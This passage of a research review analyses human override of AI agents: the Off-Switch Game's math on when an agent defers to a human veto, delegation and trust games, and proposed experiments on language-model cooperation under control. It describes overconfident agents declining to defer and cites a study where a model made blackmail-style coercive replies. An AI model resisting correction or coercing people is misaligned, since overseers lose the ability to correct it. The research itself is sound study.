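The learners described so far discover overrides by experiencing them, but an agent that plans ahead can take a veto into account before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

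Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A human who always judged correctly would allow the action when it was good and block it when it was bad, so deferring to that human would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who makes the wrong decision with probability *e* blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

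0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.4. The agent's best guess here is to act, which is wrong 40% of the time, so it gains from a veto held by anyone who is wrong less often. More generally, if the agent believes that the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*).

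| Agent's belief that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time | Error rate below which deferring is better than acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | none |

A veto could make such an agent more generous. Suppose it thinks there is only a 40% chance that its manager would approve of a large transfer. Without a veto, making the transfer is worth −2, so the agent makes none. If the manager can cancel the transfer and is wrong 10% of the time, proposing it is worth 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 3, so the agent has reason to propose it. This effect is the opposite of the hidden cost of control, and it does not require the agent to feel trusted.

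### Misjudged humans and overconfident agents

The argument for deferring depends on the human's decision carrying information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the off switch worked at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other options. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

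An agent therefore has to estimate how reliable its human is, and it may misjudge this. With the original 60% chance of a good action, suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time but the agent believes the figure is 45%. The agent expects 1.5 from deferring and 2 from acting at once, so it acts, although deferring would have been worth 5. An agent can also trust the human too much. If it defers to someone who is wrong half the time, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it expects from acting.

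Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the agent thinks its action has a 99% chance of being good when the real chance is 60%, it will not defer to a human who is wrong 5% of the time. Its average reward is then 2, when deferring would have given it 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is of little use. Designers cannot solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain agent has trouble choosing which action to propose, and this is a bigger problem when it has many options.

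For an agent that is completely certain, any chance of human error makes the veto a disadvantage. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that an agent sees a human veto only as a disadvantage if it is certain of its goal and expects no useful correction from humans.

The original model also assumes that human mistakes become less likely as more is at stake, and that the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the agent's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. Both versions assume that the agent calculates what is best for the human and acts on the result. A language model trained to be helpful may instead defer out of habit, or fail to defer when the calculation would favour deferring.

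The robot in this game also cares only about its principal. In the warehouse, a manager who looks only at the first firm's monthly accounts will cancel any transfer. An agent that cares only about those accounts would see the cancellation as a useful correction, but an agent that valued both firms equally would see it as a mistake. An agent therefore gains less from deferring to such a manager the more it cares about the other firm.

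## Delegates whose principals can take the decision back

A right to override an agent can reduce cooperation even if it has no effect on the agent, because people who deal with the agent may stop cooperating if they know someone can reverse what it does. This can happen without resentment or learning, as long as those people think ahead.

### What the sender can expect

Suppose the receiver in the trust game is a delegate, an agent that deals with others on its principal's behalf. The sender gives up 10 units, the delegate receives 30 and returns 15, and the sender ends up 5 units better off. Now let the delegate's principal cancel the return with probability *q*. The sender gets back 15(1 − *q*) on average, and avoids a loss only if

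15(1 − *q*) ≥ 10, which means *q* ≤ 1/3

A sender who expects the principal to cancel two in five returns will keep the money, even though the delegate is as generous as before.

The principal can lose more than the sender. The principal's side starts with 10 units and ends with 25 if the return goes through, or 40 if the principal cancels it. Cancelling one return in four leaves the principal's side with 28.75 on average, as long as senders keep sending. If senders expect two cancellations in five, they send nothing, and the principal's side stays at 10. This can happen even to a principal who would never cancel, if senders expect cancellations that often.

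With the roles reversed, a selfish delegate returns nothing unless its principal steps in, with probability *q*, and returns 15. The sender gets back 15*q* on average, so trust is worthwhile only if *q* is at least two-thirds.

| Chance that the principal steps in | Sender's average gain: generous delegate, selfish principal | Sender's average gain: selfish delegate, generous principal |
|---|---|---|
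| 0 | +5 | −10 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −5 |
| 1/2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2/3 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | +5 |

In general, if the delegate would return *a* and the principal would return *b*, the sender can expect

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

The right to step in raises this amount if *b* is larger than *a* and lowers it if *b* is smaller. It can therefore create or destroy trust, depending on whether the principal or the delegate is more cooperative.

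The two cases involve different powers. A veto can cancel a return but cannot raise a return of zero, so in this game it can only make the sender more cautious. To create trust, the principal needs an override or has to set a minimum return in advance. A guaranteed return of 10 would protect the sender from any loss, however selfish the delegate.

In the warehouse, suppose the first firm's agent promises to transfer 600 euros if the second firm transfers 600 first. The second firm gains 240 euros if both transfers go through and loses 180 if the first firm's manager cancels the promised transfer. It gains on average from accepting if the manager cancels fewer than four in seven promised transfers. This threshold is higher than in the trust game because the second firm's own payment also saves it money on upkeep.

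### Delegation as a way to make a promise binding

Dafoe and colleagues call the general difficulty a commitment problem, in which cooperation fails because someone cannot make a credible promise or threat. Better information does not solve it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players may understand the game perfectly and still defect, because each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other does best by cooperating. An unconditional promise would not work, because the other player could exploit it by defecting.

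A commitment device is anything that holds people to such a promise. It can be "soft", such as a penalty for breaking the promise, or "hard", such as removing the option to break it. Delegation can be a hard device if nobody can change the delegate's instructions. Dafoe and colleagues mention trusted authorities in this role, and software and secure hardware that can carry out conditional promises without a central authority.

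Delegating a decision removes the principal's option to change it, and a right to override restores that option. Others can then trust the delegate's promise only as far as they trust the principal not to override it. This is a drawback of the right, but principals often have good reasons to keep it, since the agent may be mistaken about what they want.

Two arrangements could reduce the harm done by the principal's right to cancel. The first is to make the principal compensate the sender. If the principal in the trust game has to pay the sender 10 units for cancelling, the sender cannot lose by trusting, and if the payment is 15, the principal also gains nothing by cancelling. The second is to change when the principal can use the right, which does the most harm when it can be used after the other party has acted. If the principal has to approve or reject the delegate's promise before the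 sender gives up any money, a rejection costs the sender nothing.

### More control and a worse joint result

In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, agents can serve their principals perfectly and still do badly together. The principals cannot intervene in these games, but the example of the two self-driving cars is easy to extend to overrides.

Suppose the cars agree to take turns on the beach road. Each day the one on the beach road gets 2 and the other gets 6, so each averages 4. A passenger who can override the car and thinks only about today's journey will switch from the beach road to the motorway, getting 3 instead of 2 and reducing the other passenger's payoff from 6 to 3. If both passengers do this whenever their turn comes, each averages 3, so both are worse off than under the agreement, even though each override improved that day's payoff for the passenger who made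 it.

Giving the agents nearly the same preferences does not help much. Sourbut and colleagues show that, when agents have enough actions to choose from, a game can have a single equilibrium close to the worst possible result, even if control is perfect and the agents' preferences are almost identical.

They also derive an upper limit on how much the principals lose compared with the best achievable result. Part of this limit depends on how far the agents' goals differ from their principals', and part on how well the agents pursue their goals, alone and together. An override could reduce the first part but increase the second, because agents often need binding commitments to work together. In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, principals did better on average as either control or cooperation improved. The games cannot show which effect of an override would be larger.

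### An advisor, a coach and a delegate

None of the delegation experiments discussed here measures how other people react to a right to override. The closest one varies whether a person or an AI has the final say. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants bargained in groups of three. They held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and took turns offering trades, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two players accepted or declined in private. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned money according to how much the total value of their chips rose.

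Each group played three games, each with a different form of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The Advisor recommended a move, which the participant could accept, change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a move that the participant had drafted.
- The Delegate chose and made the move itself, and the participant could not veto or change it.

Participants decided on every turn whether to use the help. The table compares each group's total gain with that of 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier study. Gains are scaled so that 1 is the largest possible, and the earlier groups averaged 0.537.

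| Form of help | Who has the final say | Difference in group gain | Share of participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Participant | +0.006 | 44.0% |
| Coach | Participant | +0.026 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | AI | +0.084 | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% preferred to play without AI. Many of those who chose the Advisor valued being able to keep control.

The Delegate's advantage is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract calls the increase significant, which it is when tested alone (*p* = 0.033). But the researchers made three such comparisons, and correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The Advisor and the Coach had no statistically detectable effect.

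Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". When participants asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed it 29.4% of the time, and these changes more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% changed their offer after hearing from the Coach. On their own, participants tended to propose smaller trades than the AI did, and the researchers suggest that participants preferred even swaps, which seem fair but create less value. The next table shows how much an accepted trade was worth to the two players together.

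| Form of help | Offers made with AI | Offers made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

These figures do not fit the explanation very well. Accepted AI-assisted offers were worth almost as much in Advisor games as in Delegate games, and there were nearly as many (158 compared with 160). Most of the gap comes from offers that participants made by hand, when there was no AI suggestion to change. The Delegate's bold offers may have encouraged other players to make better ones. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that good bargainers may have been more likely to play by hand when the alternative was to give up the decision completely.

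### What the bargaining experiment says about the final say

Comparing the Advisor with the Delegate comes closest to isolating the effect of who has the final say, because the AI proposes the move in both. The Coach also differs from the Delegate in who drafts the move, and the earlier groups also differ from it in whether the players have any AI.

Group gains were 0.078 higher with the Delegate than with the Advisor, but the main statistical tests compare each form of help with the earlier groups, not with each other. The two forms also differed in time pressure. Participants had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took about 10.5 of those seconds to respond. Advisor users had to review the recommendation in the remaining time, while Delegate users had nothing to review.

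Even without these problems, the comparison would not show that an override makes an agent less cooperative. Participants changed the AI's offers after it had made them, so the gap could arise even if the AI's own proposals were equally cooperative in both conditions. The experiment also could not measure the loss of trust in the earlier examples, because players did not know which moves came from an AI and nobody could undo a completed trade.

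Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the Delegate's move goes ahead unless the user vetoes it within a short period. One version would withhold the offer until this period ended. Other players would then never rely on an offer that the user might still withdraw, so the veto should not make them more cautious. The researchers warn that users who feel they have to check every move would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

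### Delegates that nobody can change during the game

In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied delegation in the collective-risk game. Participants played in groups of six, and if a group missed its shared target, its members had a 90% risk of losing all their remaining money. In one version, participants chose one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds for them. In another, they set a program's rules themselves, for example telling it to contribute more if the others had contributed little.

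Thirteen of the 15 groups that chose a program reached the target, as did 7 of the 8 groups that set their own rules. In an earlier experiment without delegates, 8 of 12 groups reached it. The samples are small, and three more failures among the 15 groups would have lowered their success rate to that of the groups without delegates.

Participants who delegated could not change their program once the game had started. Domingos and colleagues think this helped, because it forced people to plan for the whole game, and because people fear betrayal less when they act through a program. But people who played for themselves could change their contribution every round, so the two groups differed both in who acted and in whether they could change course. The study had no group that could override its delegates during the game, so it cannot separate these two effects. Most participants who had delegated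 said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A delegate that nobody can change helps with commitment, but Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) found that it can also be a handicap. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* reports their study of 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of loss. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 in each round, 91% of the groups without delegates reached the target, compared with about half of those with delegates. Many groups with delegates narrowly missed the target because nobody could correct a program that was contributing slightly too little.

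When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, delegating groups contributed more than the others but were no more likely to reach the target. In the first game, they contributed 91.8 units on average, well above the target of 80. The extra contributions are weak evidence of cooperativeness, because at a 50% risk a group that just meets the target earns no more on average than one that contributes nothing.

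After the first game, the researchers unexpectedly announced a second one with the same group and let participants reprogram their delegates. Participants who had delegated and whose group had failed tended to raise their contributions. Among people who played for themselves, groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than groups that had succeeded, although only seven had failed. Contributions therefore did not collapse when people could revise their delegates between games. But everyone who delegated had this chance, so the experiment cannot show whether cooperation would have been higher without it.

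The effect of delegation also seems to vary with the game. RC Trust (2026), a research centre, reports the first results of a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis in which people designed or instructed AI agents to play for them. Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game but less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. The centre describes participants as having full control, meaning that they chose the agent's rules, goals, training data or prompt. It does not mention a right to reverse the agent's decisions.

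### How people treat a partner when ChatGPT decides

The sender's choice in the trust game depends on what they expect of the delegate and its principal. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf et al., 2024) provides some evidence on these expectations. In its main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games, including the trust game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT could make the decisions for one of the two players, who still received the money.

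In some treatments chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player decided whether to delegate. The partner either gave separate answers for a human and for ChatGPT, or gave a single answer without knowing which of them would decide.

People cooperated less with ChatGPT than with a human. On a 0-to-1 index combining decisions from all five games, they scored 0.69 when a human decided and 0.65 when ChatGPT took over by chance. When the other player had chosen to delegate, the scores were 0.71 and 0.63. The researchers calculated that these choices would reduce average earnings by 6%. Letting ChatGPT take account of the other player's stated preferences did not help.

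When people did not know who would decide, they scored 0.71, about the same as with a human. They also expected others to delegate fairly often, so the mere possibility of ChatGPT deciding did not deter them. But asking people for two answers may have exaggerated the difference between the answers, as in the Zurich control game.

Part of the reduction seems to come from lower expectations. People acted as if they expected less kindness from ChatGPT, even though it represented another person. Domingos and colleagues found a similar bias in groups of three people and three programs. In the groups that missed the target, 12 of 15 people thought the humans had contributed more than the programs, although both had contributed almost the same amount.

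If people expect more from a human than from an AI, telling them that a human can override the AI might make them more willing to cooperate. Dvorak and colleagues did not test this, because players could choose whether to delegate to ChatGPT but could not reverse its decision afterwards. People could also be wrong to expect more from a human. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, ChatGPT-4 returned more than people did. Letting a human override such a model could make senders more trusting at first and then reduce what they get back.

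## What a direct test on language models has to measure

A search of preprints and the web on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that let a principal control, veto or trust a learned agent and then measured what the agent gave. The search was not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist.

Two studies measure related reactions. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), instructions that expressed trust cut one model's rate of coercive replies, such as blackmail, from 41.5% to 19.0%. The instructions gave nobody power over the model, and the study counted threats rather than gifts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone threatens. A model reads the same facts against a habit, worded mildly or forcefully, and then reports how much it would engage in the habit,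 but its answer has no consequences for it.

### A boss or a king over a shared pool

The nearest experiment gives one agent power over what the others leave behind. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each copy could take up to $30 a round, and the remainder then doubled, up to $120. In the equal version, all four decided at the same time. In the other versions, one copy moved last, after seeing what the other three had taken. This copy was either a "boss", who could take up to $30, or a "king", who could take everything left.

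An agent over-uses the pool if, in one round, it takes more than its share of what the group can take without shrinking the pool. That share is an eighth of the pool. The table shows how often the agents without special power over-used the pool, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | All equal | Under a boss | Under a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 7.8% | 63.7% |
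| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.3% | 39.8% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 8.9% | 37.6% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini | 19.8% | 65.6% | 100% |

Over-use rose sharply in four of the six models under a boss and in four under a king. GPT-4o's subordinates became slightly more restrained. The zero for GPT-4o-mini under a king means little, because the pool collapsed after about one round.

Most of this increase could come from the payoffs. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking $3 earns it 1 but reduces its share of the pool by 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. If a king is going to empty the pool, leaving the $3 there earns nothing, so the net gain from taking it is the full 1, four times as much, even for an agent that does not object to the king.

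The measure can also rise when behaviour stays the same. An eighth of the pool is $15 when the pool is full and $7.50 when it is half full, so an agent that takes $12 every round starts to count as over-using once a boss or king has drained the pool. Also, because the rules appointed the king, the other agents had no reason to see his power as a sign of distrust.

### Four conditions and what they separate

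A direct test would keep the payoffs the same and change how the control came about. Suppose the warehouse agent can transfer between 0 and 1,000 euros, and the control is a minimum of 100 euros. The same model plays in four conditions:

- No control: nobody can set a minimum.
- Drawn control: a random draw sets the minimum, and the manager has no part in it.
- Chosen control: the manager decides to set the minimum.
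- Renounced control: the manager could set the minimum but decides not to.

With invented averages of 500, 480, 400 and 550 euros, the comparisons would be as follows.

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn control and no control | −20 | The constraint itself |
| Chosen control and drawn control | −80 | The manager's decision to impose it |
| Renounced control and no control | +50 | Credit for trusting the agent |
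| Chosen control and renounced control | −150 | All three together |

The last row corresponds to Falk and Kosfeld's main comparison, which alone could not show that a third of the 150 euros was credit for restraint.

A helpful model might take the chosen minimum as a request for small transfers, so in half the sessions the manager should add that larger transfers are welcome. The same ambiguity affects studies such as *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), which tested whether explicit organisational rules limit the help agents give one another. Agents that help less when told to route requests through an administrator may simply be following the instruction.

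The condition in which control is renounced also mentions a minimum, which the condition without control does not. A fifth condition, in which a random draw results in no minimum, would show whether the credit depends on somebody's decision.

A veto on large transfers sets a maximum rather than a minimum, so the instructions should state that maximum and the experimenter should check whether transfers below it fall.

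This experiment is in one respect easier with models than with people, because a model can face each of the four conditions in a fresh session, while a person who plays all four remembers the earlier ones.

### Why the minimum needs separate analysis

A transfer of exactly 100 euros could come from an agent that would have given less if left to choose, from one that would have given more, or from one that treated the number as advice, and the average transfer doesn't separate these cases.

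*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010), an earlier version of the repetitions described above, is a clear example. In its first sample, 29 students in Jena acted as agents with the minimum set at 10. The average transfer rose slightly under control, from 13.8 to 14.7, which makes the minimum look harmless.

| Reaction to the minimum | Share of agents | Average when free | Average under the minimum |
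|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more | 59% | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| Gave the same | 14% | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Gave less | 28% | 33.3 | 16.8 |

Most of the agents who gave more had only moved up to the minimum. More than a quarter of the agents cut their gifts in half.

Dropping every answer at the minimum and comparing the rest would be a mistake, because if moderately generous answers fall to the minimum and very generous ones don't change, the average of the remaining answers goes up. The formula for the hidden cost given earlier avoids this error by averaging over all answers. The experimenter should also apply Kessler and Leider's check for movement down to the minimum, and set the minimum well below what the model usually gives, so that the model has room to give less.

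### Threats to a valid result

A model may recognise the control game from its training and reproduce the published result. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by using human experiments whose data became public after its models' knowledge cutoffs. That is impossible for a game published in 2006, so the experimenter has to change the story, the amounts and the rate at which transfers grow. The experimenter can also ask the model, in separate sessions, which experiment the instructions resemble.

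The model may also do what it expects a human participant to do. The instructions in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) could prompt this, because they describe the screen that participants see and present the model's neighbours as human. *Artificial Effort* (2026) offers a useful design, which combines a standard or human persona with the presence or absence of a promised payment. An experiment on control could likewise run every condition once with the model as an AI agent and once with it as a human employee. If control lowered transfers only for the employee, the result would be weak evidence about software agents that play no such role.

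Wording is harder to deal with, because telling a model that it is under human control changes the prompt. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) found that models' responses to defaults and suggestions often differ substantially from people's. In one of the two games in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a default number's pull on models' choices was 0.41 with neutral wording and 0.15 when the instructions said they could choose freely. An experimenter who tells only the uncontrolled agent to "choose freely" would therefore change more than whether the agent is under human control.

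Some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their public-goods game as a community project, Llama's contributions hardly changed, but o1-mini's free-riding rate fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models and found almost no difference.

*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) offers a good remedy by using five fixed wordings for each main condition, and a placebo in which a player reads a bad report about someone other than the current partner. The equivalent here is a notice that the manager has set a minimum for a different agent. If this notice lowers transfers as much as a minimum set for the agent itself, the model is reacting to the mention of control and not to being controlled.

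Control may reduce cooperation in a test without real stakes even if it would not do so with them. Ploner and colleagues paid 228 further students a flat fee, so their choices earned nobody anything. With a minimum of 10, the average transfer fell from 27.8 to 20.6, whereas control had slightly raised the average in the first Jena sample, which used real money. Students also said that control would lower their motivation at work, even in samples where it hardly changed their transfers. Training may have taught a language model the strong reaction people describe rather than the weaker one they show when money is involved.

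Points in a prompt cannot be paid out as wages, but the experimenter can check whether they affect the model's choices by changing the payoffs and seeing whether transfers change. The test also needs a condition that should change transfers, such as a direct request to give less. If even that request left transfers unchanged, a lack of response to control would not be evidence that control has no effect. Zhou and Ackerman included a comparable check, an appeal for effort, and its strength depended on the task. Essays written after the appeal won 84% of comparisons, but translations won only 62%.

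Finally, a thousand answers from one model are not a thousand subjects. In Borah's equal version, all five runs of Llama produced the same total payoff, so the last four added almost nothing. If *n* answers come in groups of *k* that share a wording, and answers within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 1,000 answers, five wordings and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 48. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of a trading agent that receives repeated requests from a counterparty, treats its data this way. It has 240 requests from 40 episodes, and calculates its margins of error by episode.

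### Why one model cannot stand for all

Even a perfect experiment on one model would show only how that model reacts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

| Model | Cooperation rate |
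|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |

GPT-5 Nano cooperates only 1.5% of the time, so a test on that model would almost certainly find no drop in cooperation under human control. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates far more often, which leaves more room for a drop. Rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models alone, although Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation. He also describes a steady decline across OpenAI's generations, but this partly reflects model size, since the lowest rates come from small models and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperates almost as often as GPT-4o Mini.

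Models with similar averages can also cooperate for different reasons. In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, though he acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end. The test should therefore use a single round, where a model that cooperates only to avoid retaliation has no reason to do so.

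A test also cannot rely on one game to represent all others. Na and colleagues created short descriptions of people from records of earlier experiments and used them to help a model simulate new participants. A description with one well-chosen trait improved predictions when the rules of the same type of game changed. But such descriptions sometimes made predictions for another type of game worse than they were with no description. A model that matches people in the trust game may therefore still react to control quite differently than people do.

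The experimenter should first test many models to see how much each gives freely, then choose several from different developers, including generous and selfish ones. The experimenter should report a separate result for each model and count each model as one observation in any claim about language models in general.

### Training with an override and then removing it

The four conditions test how an already trained model reacts to being told that humans have control over it. To find out whether override changes what an agent learns, researchers would have to train some agents with override and others without it, then remove the override and compare how the two groups behave.

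A direct test has to compare agents that had the same amount of training, because any training can change how much a model gives. *Social Priors* (2026) trained prosocial and antisocial versions of models and had them play the sender in a $10 trust game. The original OLMo model sent an unfamiliar person $2.3, its prosocial version $3.4 and its antisocial version $1.1. In another model, even the antisocial version sent more than the original. The amounts sent by the antisocial versions also varied considerably between training runs.

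All the agents should therefore start as copies of one model and play the same game with the same partners and rewards. They would train in four groups:

- Nobody intervenes.
- A manager raises low transfers.
- A manager cancels high transfers.
- A technical fault cancels transfers as often as the manager does.

Researchers should record what each agent attempted as well as what took effect. After removing the override, they should measure the agents' choices before any further learning, then let learning resume to see whether cooperation recovers. Each training run counts as one observation, however many games the agent plays afterwards.

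The repeated-game calculation predicts that an agent that learns only from reward will cooperate less after the override ends, so a drop in cooperation is not enough to show resentment. Comparing the agents that lost transfers to a technical fault with those whose manager cancelled them helps separate the two explanations. If both groups became equally uncooperative, the lost rewards would be enough to explain the change. If the agents whose manager cancelled transfers gave less, despite losing the same transfers, the fact that a person had intervened would have affected their cooperation.
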